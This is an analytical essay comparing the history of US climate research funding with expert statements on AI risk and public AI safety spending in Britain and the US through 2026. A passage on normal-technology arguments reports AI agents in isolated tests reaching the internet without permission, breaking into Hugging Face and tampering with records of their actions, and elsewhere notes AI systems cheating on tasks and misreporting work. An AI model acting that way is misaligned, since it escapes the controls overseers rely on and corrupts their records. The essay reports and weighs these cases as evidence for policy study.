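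Pielke returned to the point in 2004, when President George W. Bush's science adviser, John Marburger, said that the program's annual report had "no implications for policy". In *USGCRP and Policy Relevance* (2004), Pielke called this a massive failure after some $30 billion of public spending. He thought participants treated policy as dangerous to touch, and that the research fed an endless debate about the science. The year before, he and Dan Sarewitz had argued that the main beneficiaries were scientists, who got more money, and Republicans who preferred research to energy policy. According to Pielke's article *Trump Comes for Climate Research* (The Honest Broker, 2025), members of an Academy committee shouted at the two when they presented this argument.

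Defenders of the program point to what it discovered. The National Research Council wrote in 2010 that the program had made "enormous contributions" to the understanding of climate change and had supplied key results to the IPCC. The Council also described later efforts to make the program more useful, including a plan in the late 1990s to give decision makers regional information and a set of 21 reports under the next administration. The National Academies argued in their 2017 review that a better understanding of what is changing helps people in government and business cope. Some agency officials had defended keeping the research apart from policy. They told GAO in 1989 that policymakers would otherwise steer it improperly and favour visible, immediate problems over uncertain, long-term ones.

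These replies are mostly about whether the science was good, which Pielke did not deny. The officials' argument is better, because a program that told politicians what they wanted to hear would have been useless. But that argument is a reason to keep politicians from influencing the findings, and it doesn't justify leaving their questions out of the research plan. Pielke's case is stronger on the mandate than on the consequences. Industry lobbying and the unpopularity of energy taxes did much to prevent limits on emissions in the 1990s, and more practical research might not have overcome either.

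His appraisal also supports the idea that research was a substitute for policy less strongly than it first appears to. In 1995 he blamed a breakdown in the legislative process, the participants' outlook and the habits of American science policy since the Second World War. He did not blame a White House plan to delay. Scientists and research managers left to themselves would have produced much the same program. The program's shortfall shows that research could take the place of policy, whatever its founders intended.

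### What the dates can separate

The new money is hard to explain without both the agencies' work and the events of 1987–88. If the drought and the election had come with no committee and no joint plan, Congress would probably have produced something like the 1978 Act. If the committee had finished its table in a cool, wet year with no promises to keep, OMB would probably have done what it had already said it would, and coordinated the existing money without adding any.

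Reluctance to regulate helps explain why the government responded by funding research, and it also helps explain much of the jump in the second request. The American Institute of Physics takes a similar view. It attributes the money to the public anxiety of 1988, which forced politicians to take some visible step, and to a general rise in science budgets. It also notes that politicians unwilling to regulate fuels could still promise research. Agreement among the assessments was a background factor, because it allowed officials to take the subject seriously without first holding another inquiry.

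These causes worked together partly because supporters could back the program for different reasons. In *Trump Comes for Climate Research*, Pielke writes that Democrats hoped the program would stimulate action on climate, while Republicans hoped it would replace action. Congress passed the 1990 Act unanimously.

Two pairs of causes are still hard to separate. Between the refusal of 1987 and the request of January 1989, OMB received a joint plan and also saw a summer of alarming headlines. The published budgets don't show which one persuaded it, though OMB's replies to the agencies in the autumn of 1988 might. Policy studies may have been neglected because earth scientists were building a program for themselves or because the White House was avoiding decisions, and either would have led to the same cut. The FY1991 request is even harder to explain. It was the first whose whole budget cycle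 came after the drought, the first prepared by Bush's own officials and the first to draw on the committee's ranked research plan, so three of the four explanations predict an increase in that year.

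## What do expert statements on AI risk establish, compared with a climate assessment?

Officials who worry about AI have no equivalent to the series of Academy panels that had agreed by 1989 that the Earth would warm. Experts have produced signed statements, a large commissioned assessment, a research plan and several surveys. The signed statements are the best known, and they mainly show how many eminent people will publicly endorse a concern. The closest thing to Charney's range for climate sensitivity is a set of three estimates in a September 2026 paper. Two of the three are uncertain enough that the acceleration the paper's authors fear might never start.

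### What the signatures show

The most famous statement is one sentence long. In May 2023 its signers called "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), they included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, who run OpenAI and Google DeepMind, two of the leading AI companies, also signed.

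The sentence gives no probability, date or mechanism. Someone who put the chance of extinction at one in a thousand could sign it alongside someone who put the chance at one in two. The sentence did show that leading researchers and company heads would publicly call extinction a serious possibility, which many people had doubted.

In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, asked for much more: a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until there was strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that developers could do it safely. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counted over 50,000 signatures, including those of five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and politicians. The signatures are impressive evidence of public concern, but most of the signers had no special knowledge of AI. Their condition also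 requires someone to judge when scientists agree, and they did not say who.

"Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026, is better evidence about expert opinion because its signers work at AI companies. They included senior executives, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan 2026). The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They argued that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results.

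*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) contains a copy of the list made on the day of publication, with 1,134 signers, 267 of them anonymous. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, reproduced a rough count by company. About 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's and DeepMind's. The head counts came from LinkedIn and presumably include sales and office staff, so the share among researchers was probably higher. It means little that the other 96% didn't sign, since people have many reasons not to sign a public letter.

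The employees who signed the letter see systems that outsiders don't, so their worry is informative. But OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, and Anthropic's chief executive signed it, so signing carried little risk for many of them. Competing companies also have a commercial reason to want any slowdown to apply to everyone.

The harshest criticism came from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks the letter understates the danger. He objected to its opening remark that a good future with AI "is not guaranteed". He wrote that experts disagree about whether AI has a 2–20% chance of destroying civilisation or a chance above 90%, and that if engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, someone would close it at once. Mowshowitz agreed that the letter was soft, but thought the ambiguity was deliberate and correct because it let people who disagreed about the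 danger sign it.

He is probably right about how to collect signatures, but the reader then learns nothing about the disagreement. Charney's panel, by contrast, explained where each end of its range came from.

### A longer argument from 22 researchers

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), the paper of 28 September, has an argument as well as signatures. It defines an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Its 22 authors include Hinton, Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. They wrote in a personal capacity for a University of Cambridge programme, according to *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026).

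The experts start from evidence that AI systems already do much of the work of building AI. By Anthropic's own figures, AI wrote over 80% of the company's approved code by May 2026, up from a few percent in January 2025. The company also reported that by August 2026 AI was doing 26% of its research and development under light human supervision, up from 1% in March. The experts also note that AI systems cheat on tasks, misreport their work and fail at some debugging that experienced researchers can do.

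Better systems would then amount to more and faster researchers, who would build still better systems. Chan and colleagues estimate that there could be about 20 million such researchers, with a possible tenfold error either way. They divided OpenAI's capacity, about 10 trillion tokens (small chunks of text) a day, by the roughly 500,000 tokens a model produces on a task that takes a person a working day. The calculation assumes that an expert-level system would cost no more to run than today's systems.

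Four things could stop the loop. New ideas may get harder to find. Experiments may need more computing power than companies have. Some tasks may be hard to automate, and some processes, such as training runs of three months or more, take time. The authors think the evidence suggests that the difficulty of finding new ideas would not be enough to stop the loop. They also report that the limited data on computing power point against a software-driven explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but nobody knows whether they do.

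Charney's panel looked for an effect that could make the warming negligible and could not find one. Chan and colleagues, by contrast, looked for effects that could prevent an intelligence explosion and found one they can't rule out. They acknowledge this and conclude only that the possibility of an explosion deserves urgent attention.

Some of the caution was lost in reporting, as Hansen's was in 1988. Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, wrote that the authors expect self-improving AI "will create" an intelligence explosion, but they had written that it "could". Olson did list their doubts later in the article.

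### The assessment that governments ordered

The International AI Safety Report is the only AI document here that closely resembles a climate assessment. Nations at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Bletchley mandated the series, and Bengio chairs it. For the second edition, published in February 2026, 29 nations, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD each nominated an adviser, but Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) stress in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that the more than 100 experts had full discretion over the content. The advisers come from across political divides. The interim edition from the British science department, DSIT (2024), already listed members from China, Canada and the European Union.

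The *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers what general-purpose AI can do, how that might change, and what risks are emerging. It also reviews the current state of risk management and safeguards (Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, 2026). It makes no specific policy recommendations, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

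The AI report has a far wider scope than Charney's. His panel left out fuel use and social effects so that it could answer one question with one range. The AI report has to cover biological and cyber attacks, lost jobs and loss of control over AI systems, which can't be measured in a common unit. A minister could learn a great deal from it but would have no figure to use in setting a budget.

In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly agreed to set up its own scientific panel on AI, with 40 experts who write a yearly report intended to inform policy without prescribing it. This brings AI assessment closer to the IPCC's arrangement because all member states have a part in choosing the panel, but the members serve in a personal capacity and do not represent governments.

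### A research plan, and many of the same people

The *Singapore Consensus* (2025) is a research plan, like those of the 1980s. It sets out what scientists should study to make AI systems safe. One part covers building trustworthy systems, which means specifying what a system is for, designing it to do that, and verifying that it does. Another covers control after release, which means monitoring individual systems and the spread of AI through the world, and studying how society can withstand failures. The planning committee's eight members came from universities and institutes in the United States, Canada, China and Singapore. People who disagree about the risk of extinction can support a plan like this, because checking whether a system follows its specification is useful whether or not that risk is real.

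The AI documents are less independent of one another than their number suggests. Bengio signed the one-sentence statement of 2023, chairs the safety report, helped plan the *Singapore Consensus* and co-wrote the September paper. Dawn Song of Berkeley, who also works for Meta, helped plan the *Singapore Consensus*, signed "Pacing the Frontier" and co-wrote the September paper. Sören Mindermann coordinated the writing of the *Singapore Consensus* and contributed to both the safety report and the September paper. Because of this overlap, four documents that raise similar concerns are weaker evidence than four separate inquiries would be. Climate science had the same overlap, since people who planned research also assessed it.

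| Document | Who asked for it | Who chose the authors | Question | Quantity and range | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charney report, 1979 | President's science adviser | The Academy's climate board | How much would doubled carbon dioxide warm the Earth? | Climate sensitivity, 1.5–4.5°C | Panel explained each model's likely errors and widened the range |
| Center for AI Safety sentence, 2023 | No government | Signers chose themselves | Should preventing extinction be a priority? | None | Those who disagreed did not sign |
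| "Pacing the Frontier", 2026 | No government | Company employees chose themselves | Should governments prepare ways to slow AI? | None | Wording vague enough for people with different views |
| Chan and colleagues, 2026 | No government | Authors wrote in a personal capacity | Could automated AI research cause an explosion? | Returns to research effort, central estimates 1.2–1.9 | Authors list doubts and evidence against |
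| International AI Safety Report, 2026 | Governments at Bletchley | Report's leaders; governments nominated advisers | What can AI do, what are the risks, what safeguards exist? | No single quantity | Critics of extinction warnings among the contributors |
| *Singapore Consensus*, 2025 | Singapore's government hosted the meeting | Planning committee of eight | What should safety researchers study? | None | A list that people with different fears can share |

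### Could task length play the part of climate sensitivity?

Climate sensitivity was useful because it estimated how much the planet would warm if carbon dioxide doubled, and because separate laboratories could calculate it and outsiders could compare their models. A counterpart for AI would also need to estimate what would happen under a stated condition, and different teams would have to be able to check the estimate.

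One candidate comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. Its researchers record how long tasks take skilled people, then find the task length at which an AI system succeeds about half the time. According to Chan and colleagues' summary of the results, this length at first doubled about every seven months, and since 2024 it has doubled about every three months.

If AI can now do a two-day task (16 hours of work), a three-month project of about 500 hours is five doublings of task length away. That would take 15 months if task length doubles every three months, and almost three years if it doubles every seven. In the paper's own extrapolation of the recent trend, AI completes projects of several months by mid-2028.

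The growth in task length is a trend, more like Keeling's record of carbon dioxide than an estimate of climate sensitivity. Keeling showed that carbon dioxide was rising but could not show what the rise would do, and the task-length trend has the same limit. Its rate has also more than doubled within a few years, so it describes a particular period rather than a stable property of AI systems. It is a less solid measurement than Keeling's, because laboratories measuring carbon dioxide sample the same air, while those measuring task length may choose different tasks. The September paper also points out that success on tests does not always carry over into useful work.

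The half-success threshold is an odd choice for judging danger, because the success rate that matters depends on how a system is used. A company would not trust its payroll to a system that fails half the time, but an attacker who can try a thousand times may need only one success. The measure also does not show whether a system will attempt something harmful. A longer task length makes some disasters possible, but that does not mean any particular disaster is likely.

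### Asking the experts for a number

The other obvious candidate is the probability that experts assign to catastrophe. It concerns the danger directly, unlike climate sensitivity, and anyone can compare it with other risks.

In late 2023, AI Impacts, a research project, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, the median respondent said 5%. The mean was about 16%, because a minority gave very high figures. Another group, asked about the same outcome occurring because humans could not control AI, gave a median of 10%. This narrower event can't be more likely than the wider one that contains it, so the answers depend at least partly on the wording.

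Consulting people with better forecasting records has not settled the disagreement over AI risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, specialists in AI risk gave a median estimate of 3% for extinction from AI by 2100, while superforecasters, who had been unusually accurate on other questions, gave 0.38%. The two groups argued for months, with prizes for persuasive reasoning, but their estimates barely converged. The specialists' estimate was about eight times the superforecasters', and Soares's two camps are even further apart.

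The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car crash from millions of earlier crashes, and astronomers can estimate the chance of an asteroid impact from craters and the physics of orbits. Extinction from AI has no record of similar events and no tested theory, so estimates of its probability can rest only on personal judgement. It is also nearly impossible to check how good a forecaster is at such questions. If 20 years pass without an extinction, forecasts of 1% and 0.01% will both look right. Narayanan and Kapoor added that a government restricting what people may do owes them reasons they can examine, and that a private estimate does not meet this requirement.

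The usual reply is that every decision implies a probability. A government that ignores AI extinction is acting as though the chance were close to zero, and it has no better evidence for zero than for 5%. I find this partly persuasive, because officials cannot avoid making a judgement, but it does not make 5% a measurement. Narayanan and Kapoor can also answer that some policies, such as better defences against cyber attacks, make sense across the whole range of probabilities.

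A surveyed probability also combines things that the Charney report kept separate. It depends on how fast companies build AI, how governments react and whether the technical problems turn out to be easy. If governments act on a warning and lower the true probability, the forecaster who issued it looks alarmist.

### Returns to research effort

A less familiar quantity comes closer. Chan and colleagues ask what would happen to the pace of progress if AI did all AI research while the stock of computers stayed about the same. Like a doubling of carbon dioxide, this is a condition that nobody has to predict in order to study the consequence. They write the growth of software quality, A, as

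dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

where E is the amount of research labour, λ (lambda, unrelated to Charney's λ) measures how much extra labour helps, and β (beta) measures how much harder new ideas become to find as software improves. Once AI does all the research, better software means proportionally more research labour, so E rises in step with A. The growth rate of A then depends on A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, each improvement makes the next one come faster. The authors call the ratio λ/β the returns to research effort, r, and the threshold is 1.

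They take their values from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who estimated them from the history of three areas of AI research. On average λ was 1.40 and β was 1.01, which makes r about 1.39. Each doubling of software quality then takes about 76% as long as the one before. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times faster than today in about 17 months.

The same arithmetic with other values of r, keeping β at 1.01, shows how much depends on it.

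| r | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Time until progress is ten times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.73, the bottom of one 90% range | 21% longer | Never; progress slows down |
| 1.0, the threshold | The same | Never; progress stays steady |
| 1.2, the lowest central estimate | 13% shorter | About 31 months |
| 1.39, the average | 24% shorter | About 17 months |
| 1.9, the highest central estimate | 47% shorter | About 9 months |

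The 90% ranges for the three areas are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Two of them include values at which the explosion does not happen. By contrast, every value in Charney's range meant a warmer planet, so a sceptic and a believer could argue about how much warming to expect.

The estimate also rests on weaker evidence. Laboratory measurements supported Charney's figure for the extra heating, whereas Ho and Whitfill had to estimate research labour from the number of people who had published papers in each area. Chan and colleagues admit that nobody has settled what A should measure, since software can improve by running more cheaply or by doing new things. Computing power grew quickly in the same years and may have produced some of the progress credited to ideas, which would make the estimate of r too high. Leaving out improvements made after a model's main training would make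 it too low. Economists have tested the formula on growth of a few percent a year, far below the rates it has to describe here.

The philosopher Toby Ord raises a different objection. In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), he argues that growth towards infinity is harder to achieve than recent economic models imply, and that these models neglect generation time, the time it takes to go once around the loop. In the figures above, software quality is supposed to double in 2.6 months by the third doubling, which is less than one three-month training run, and in about two weeks by the ninth. Companies would have to get most of those gains by improving existing models, or make each new generation much better than the last. Ord still thinks growth could be faster than exponential, so his argument makes the most extreme outcomes less likely without ruling out a dangerous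 acceleration.

Even a precise value of r would describe speed and not harm, but climate sensitivity did not measure harm either. The advantage of r over a surveyed probability is that better data could narrow the estimate. The data needed include how companies divide their research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems, and the companies hold most of this data.

### The case that AI is a normal technology

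Narayanan and Kapoor doubt the numbers, and they also doubt that AI will change society quickly. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed economies over decades while people stayed in charge. It treats inventing a better method, turning it into products and getting organisations to use them as separate steps. A new model can appear in months, but a hospital that wants to use it has to test it, retrain staff and work out who is liable for mistakes. Factories took about forty years to get the full benefit of electric power because owners had to rearrange buildings and working practices. If AI spreads at anything like that speed, people will have time to notice failures and fix them.

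Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a system's ability from its power, which an organisation can limit by restricting what the system has access to, recording what it does and requiring a person to approve important steps. They argue against the familiar story in which an AI pursues a harmless goal so literally that it destroys everything in its way. They say a system that bad at understanding instructions would have failed at smaller jobs first, and nobody would have given it a large one. They want governments to focus on resilience, the ability to absorb and recover from failures. They also argue that keeping powerful AI in a few hands would concentrate power and create single points of failure.

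The September paper directly answers the point about slow adoption. An AI company can use its own systems for research without waiting for hospitals or factories to change. The work is digital, results are often easy to check, and the company can put an improved system to work almost immediately, so the feedback loop could run while most of the economy was still adapting. But Chan and colleagues accept that even superhuman systems might not speed up other technologies much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time.

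The argument about smaller jobs works for a system that misunderstands what people want, but not for one that behaves well while it is being tested. Mowshowitz quotes a Google DeepMind safety researcher who signed the July letter: "We cannot yet test whether it will keep behaving well when it matters."

In July 2026, OpenAI gave about 1,200 AI agents a set of hacking tests to do in isolation from one another. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents set up a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with records of what they had done. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on controls such as isolation and record-keeping. They could fairly reply that people discovered the breach and that engineers improve controls after accidents, as they did with earlier technologies. The incident is a reason to be less confident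 in today's controls, but it is much weaker evidence about the risk of extinction.

The two camps share more evidence than their conclusions suggest. Chan and colleagues cite Kapoor and Narayanan's work on how unreliable AI agents are, and Kapoor and Narayanan are both listed as contributors to the International AI Safety Report. The camps disagree mainly about what will happen once AI can do most AI research, which it cannot do yet. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found no consensus on whether automated research would make progress accelerate or level off. It also warned that new data might not settle the matter, because the two sides start from different assumptions about how AI research works. If AI wrote nearly all of a company's code, someone who thinks experiments are the bottleneck could reasonably expect no explosion in AI progress, while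 someone who thinks skilled labour is the bottleneck could expect one soon.

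## Has public research money followed expert statements on AI risk?

The British government announced £100 million for an AI taskforce five weeks before researchers and company heads signed the one-sentence extinction statement of May 2023. The United States set up an AI safety institute after the statement and has given it about $10 million a year. Officials in both countries have mostly justified the money by growth, national security and competition with other countries. The tests that worked on the climate requests of 1989 and 1990 also work here. They are whether the money came after the warning, what reason officials gave for it, and whether it was new.

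### Britain's £100 million

In the Integrated Review Refresh, an update of its foreign and defence policy published on 13 March 2023, the UK government promised a taskforce on foundation models, the large AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT. The Future of Life Institute's open letter, which asked for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, is dated 22 March. The government announced £100 million for the taskforce on 24 April, and the extinction statement came out on 30 May.

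The taskforce came before both warnings, so the pause letter could at most have affected its size. IBTimes UK's *British government announces £100 million investment into new AI Taskforce* mentions the letter but treats the money as part of the race to develop AI and profit from it.

The government's stated reasons fit that reading. In its press release, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, it justified the funding on the grounds of economic growth, "sovereign" national capability and wider use of AI. It cited research suggesting that broad adoption could triple the growth rate of national productivity. Officials planned to spend the money on infrastructure and on buying AI for public services, with the first pilots due within six months. The government had already announced about £900 million more for computing power in the Budget.

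The plan included safety from the start as a way to get people to use the technology. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, said "the greatest capability we can develop" was in the safety and reliability of these systems, because it would give businesses and the public the confidence to adopt them.

In June the government appointed the investor Ian Hogarth as the taskforce's chairman. He had published an essay in April urging companies to slow the race towards very powerful AI. In its announcement, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, the government now promised that the taskforce would "lead vital AI safety research". The budget was still £100 million.

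This is the best case for expert warnings having influenced British spending. The extinction statement came out between the two announcements, as a fund for infrastructure and public services became one that would lead safety research. But the only evidence of influence is the order of events. Donelan had already put safety first in April, and appointing Hogarth as chairman, given his views, could have changed the emphasis without any public statement. As with NASA's relabelled satellites in 1990, the total did not grow, but in Britain the work itself seems to have changed along with the label.

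The assessment reports came too late to have prompted this funding. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, around the time of the Bletchley summit. The department that paid for the institute published the interim edition of the International AI Safety Report in May 2024. As with the national climate assessments, the government funded the work before it had the report.

### What Britain pays for now

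The government renamed the body the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Ten days later, ministers cited the 2025 International AI Safety Report in a statement to Parliament describing the risks the institute would deal with (reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Monday 24th February 2025*, 2025). The statement documents a link between an expert assessment and a government research body. The two founding climate requests mostly lack such a link to the Academy's assessments. But ministers cited the report to explain what an existing institute was for, which is a much weaker link than citing it to justify a sum of money.

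The British institute's budget is about $80 million a year, or very roughly £60 million. This is calculated from ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), which gives the American institute's budget as $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British one. So funding has continued well past the initial £100 million, through a change of governing party.

Some British money goes to outside researchers. In 2025 the institute opened a £5 million Challenge Fund with grants of up to £200,000, enough for 25 projects at the maximum. The government said the work would strengthen the country's defences and raise public trust, which would remove barriers to adopting AI. A Conservative government had made nearly the same argument for the taskforce two years earlier.

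The Alignment Project comes closest to AI safety research in the narrow sense, because it funds work on making advanced systems do what people intend. The institute launched it in July 2025 with about £15 million. Some of that money came from charities and from companies such as Anthropic and Amazon, so not all of it was public spending. The project published a research agenda with questions for mathematicians, economists and cognitive scientists as well as computer scientists. Applicants had to propose work on one of those questions, but did not need a view on the probability of extinction.

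Whether to include a fourth scheme in the total depends on how AI safety is defined. Sims reported in the magazine Security Matters that the Laboratory for AI Security Research started with £8.22 million of government money. Its partners include the intelligence agency GCHQ and the Ministry of Defence's laboratory, and its stated aims are cyber resilience and economic growth. It would count if AI safety includes protection against AI-assisted hacking, but not if the main interest is loss of control over AI.

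### Ten million dollars a year

The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute in 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal laboratory for measurement and technical standards. The institute continued after the change of president, but with a different name and mission, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and by November 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

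Although it has been renamed, its funding has changed little. Congress let NIST spend up to $10 million on it in FY2024, under a budget passed in March 2024, ten months after the extinction statement. For FY2025 Congress passed a year-long stopgap in place of ordinary spending bills, and funding for NIST's laboratories stayed at $857.2 million.

Congress's FY2026 instructions, quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in commerce justice and science bill*, gave "no less than" $55 million to NIST's AI research and measurement work and "up to" $10 million of NIST's AI money to CAISI. They therefore set a minimum for NIST's AI research as a whole but not for CAISI.

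The FY2026 increase in NIST's funding is no evidence that Congress was responding to warnings about AI. NIST's main research account rose by $392 million. When the bill appeared, the advocacy group ARI welcomed "a major increase" for NIST and called the funding a sign that both parties were prioritising American leadership in AI. But local projects chosen by members of Congress account for more than the whole increase. According to *NIST Budget Update*, by NIST budget officials Gates and Szakal (2026), funding for these projects went from nothing to $405.3 million, while funding for the laboratories fell from $857.2 million to $843.9 million.

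The center has also stopped publishing its research, it has no permanent leader, and former officials told the Associated Press that the White House recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News. Critics fear that the White House could alter or soften the findings to suit the industry. Others think a closer connection to the President might bring in more money. The climate precedent gives them some support, since the Committee on Earth Sciences gained a lot from the budget office's participation. However, the committee published its plans, and outside scientists reviewed them.

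### An increase inside a shrinking budget

The FY2027 request would raise CAISI's budget from $11.0 million to $28.0 million, an increase of about 155%. (NIST's starting figure is slightly above the $10 million ceiling, probably because the two figures cover different things.) This is the first large increase proposed under the present administration, and in percentage terms it is far larger than the 42% increase the White House requested for global change research in 1989.

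The proposed increase for CAISI would not add to NIST's total. The request cuts the laboratories from $843.9 million to $729.2 million while CAISI gains $17.0 million, so the rest of the laboratories' work would have to lose $131.7 million, or about 16%. A supporter of AI safety research can still count the $17.0 million as a gain for the subject. In 1989, however, officials asked for additional money for the global change program, and every agency in it stood to benefit, whereas managers elsewhere in NIST have good reason to resent the CAISI increase.

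Neither the employees' letter "Pacing the Frontier" nor the paper by Alan Chan and his colleagues on automated AI research can have prompted the FY2027 request. On the usual budget calendar, agencies sent their proposals to the White House in September 2025, ten months before the letter came out and a year before the paper did.

Gates and Szakal say its purpose is to accelerate AI innovation, the worldwide adoption of American AI and American "dominance over foreign competitors", as outlined in the President's AI Action Plan. The center would also test commercial systems for cyber, chemical and biological threats, examine Chinese models and assess the state of AI progress. Much of that testing is safety research by any reasonable definition, so the stated purpose describes the work less well than it did in the climate program. The request is based on a government plan, as it was in 1989.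 But the Action Plan states the administration's policy, whereas the climate planners relied on research plans that scientists had written.

Members of Congress who want the money make similar arguments. House members (2026) urged appropriators to fund NIST's work on testing, security and interpretability (finding out how AI systems reach their outputs), arguing that it was critical to keeping "the United States' edge". Brian Babin, who chairs the House Science Committee, supported a bill to establish the center in law, citing cybersecurity, American leadership and the Chinese Communist Party's heavy investment in AI (*Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup*). In January 2026 the President's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, that the center "can certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026).

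Competition with China helps justify AI research spending to people who doubt the expert warnings, much as El Niño helped justify the first climate request. A member of Congress who finds talk of extinction absurd can still vote to examine Chinese models and to find weaknesses that hackers could exploit. As with the climate documents, a budget document can't rule out that expert warnings moved supporters, who then chose other arguments to persuade their colleagues.

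Obernolte's bill would authorise $20 million a year from FY2027 to FY2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). That is $8 million less than the President requested for FY2027, and appropriators would still have to provide the money each year. MeriTalk traces the idea of making the center permanent to a bipartisan task force of House members in the previous Congress, so a report did help bring about this legislation, though it was written by politicians.

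Congress has not settled the FY2027 figure. It had passed none of its regular spending bills when the fiscal year began on 1 October, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026), and a stopgap law continues funding until 11 December, largely at FY2026 levels. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* describes AI, quantum science, and weather and climate research all as ways to "enhance American competitiveness".

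### University grants and the missing row

The National Science Foundation had a dedicated AI safety research program, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, with $20 million over two years. It invited proposals early in 2023, before the extinction statement, and part of the money came from Open Philanthropy, a private funder that had supported such research for years. Open Philanthropy's interest and the agency's willingness to run the competition explain the program better than any public statement does.

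Future university grants depend heavily on the foundation's total budget. ASME's *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts* puts that budget at $8.75 billion in FY2026 and the FY2027 request at about $4.0 billion. The House and the Senate both rejected a cut of that size. House appropriators backed a 20% cut, and the Senate committee proposed a modest increase (McKenzie, 2026, *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed*). A 20% cut would be about $1.75 billion, more than sixty times the CAISI request, so the dispute over the foundation's budget could easily matter more to safety researchers at universities than the one over CAISI's.

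The US government publishes a crosscut of AI research across agencies, but it doesn't appear to have a row for safety. Without one, nobody can say with confidence what the government spends on AI safety research. An official who wanted to double the amount would first have to decide which projects at the National Science Foundation, the Defense Department and NIST count as safety research, as the Committee on Earth Sciences had to do for global change in 1988. Until someone does this, people will use the CAISI figure as the total in most public arguments, though it probably understates what the government spends.

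### The sums and their dates

In April 2024, after the extinction statement and the Bletchley summit, Canada's government promised C$50 million over five years for a national AI safety institute. This was about 2% of a C$2.4 billion package that went mostly to computing power. At C$10 million a year, the commitment is larger than the American one relative to the size of each economy. Canada also contributes to the Alignment Project.

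| Money | When | Amount | Relation to expert warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK taskforce | March–April 2023 | £100 million | Promised before both 2023 warnings; moved towards safety research after the second (sequence only) |
| UK AI Security Institute | 2026 | About $80 million a year | Ministers cited the International AI Safety Report for its role (documented), with no sum attached |
| UK Laboratory for AI Security Research | 2024 | £8.22 million to start | Sequence only; justified by cyber defence and growth |
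| UK Challenge Fund | 2025 | £5 million | Sequence only; justified by defence and public trust |
| Alignment Project | July 2025 | About £15 million, partly private | Sequence only |
| US institute, FY2024 | March 2024 | Up to $10 million | Sequence only |
| US institute, FY2025 | 2025 | About the same, under a stopgap | No response visible |
| US institute, FY2026 | January 2026 | Up to $10 million | No response visible |
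| US institute, FY2027 request | Spring 2026 | $28.0 million | Justified by the AI Action Plan |
| US National Science Foundation program | Early 2023 | $20 million, partly private | Opened before the extinction statement |
| Canadian institute | April 2024 | C$50 million over five years | Sequence only |
| White House accord | September 2026 | None | No public research money followed |

The amounts can't be added up, because some are yearly budgets, others are totals over several years, and the British institute's budget may include some of the grants.

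The table best supports the common account in 2023 and 2024. Within a year of the extinction statement, Britain and the United States had set up safety institutes and Canada had promised one. That timing is unlikely to be a coincidence, but the three governments were also reacting to the same products, especially ChatGPT, and to one another, since the Bletchley summit brought them together. Expert warnings could have influenced the choice of a safety institute over another kind of AI body even if they did not produce the money. The American budget is evidence against any stronger claim, because Congress has kept it level through two years in which the warnings grew longer, better argued and more widely signed.

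### Since the warnings of 2026

The most visible government response to this year's warnings has been the White House accord of 29 September, in which leading AI companies agreed to police themselves. The President asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing", and his administration has not said how it will monitor them, according to ABC News. The accord could not have provided public research money, because only Congress can do that. The companies could have promised to fund outside researchers themselves, but the reported terms concern internal controls and auditors.

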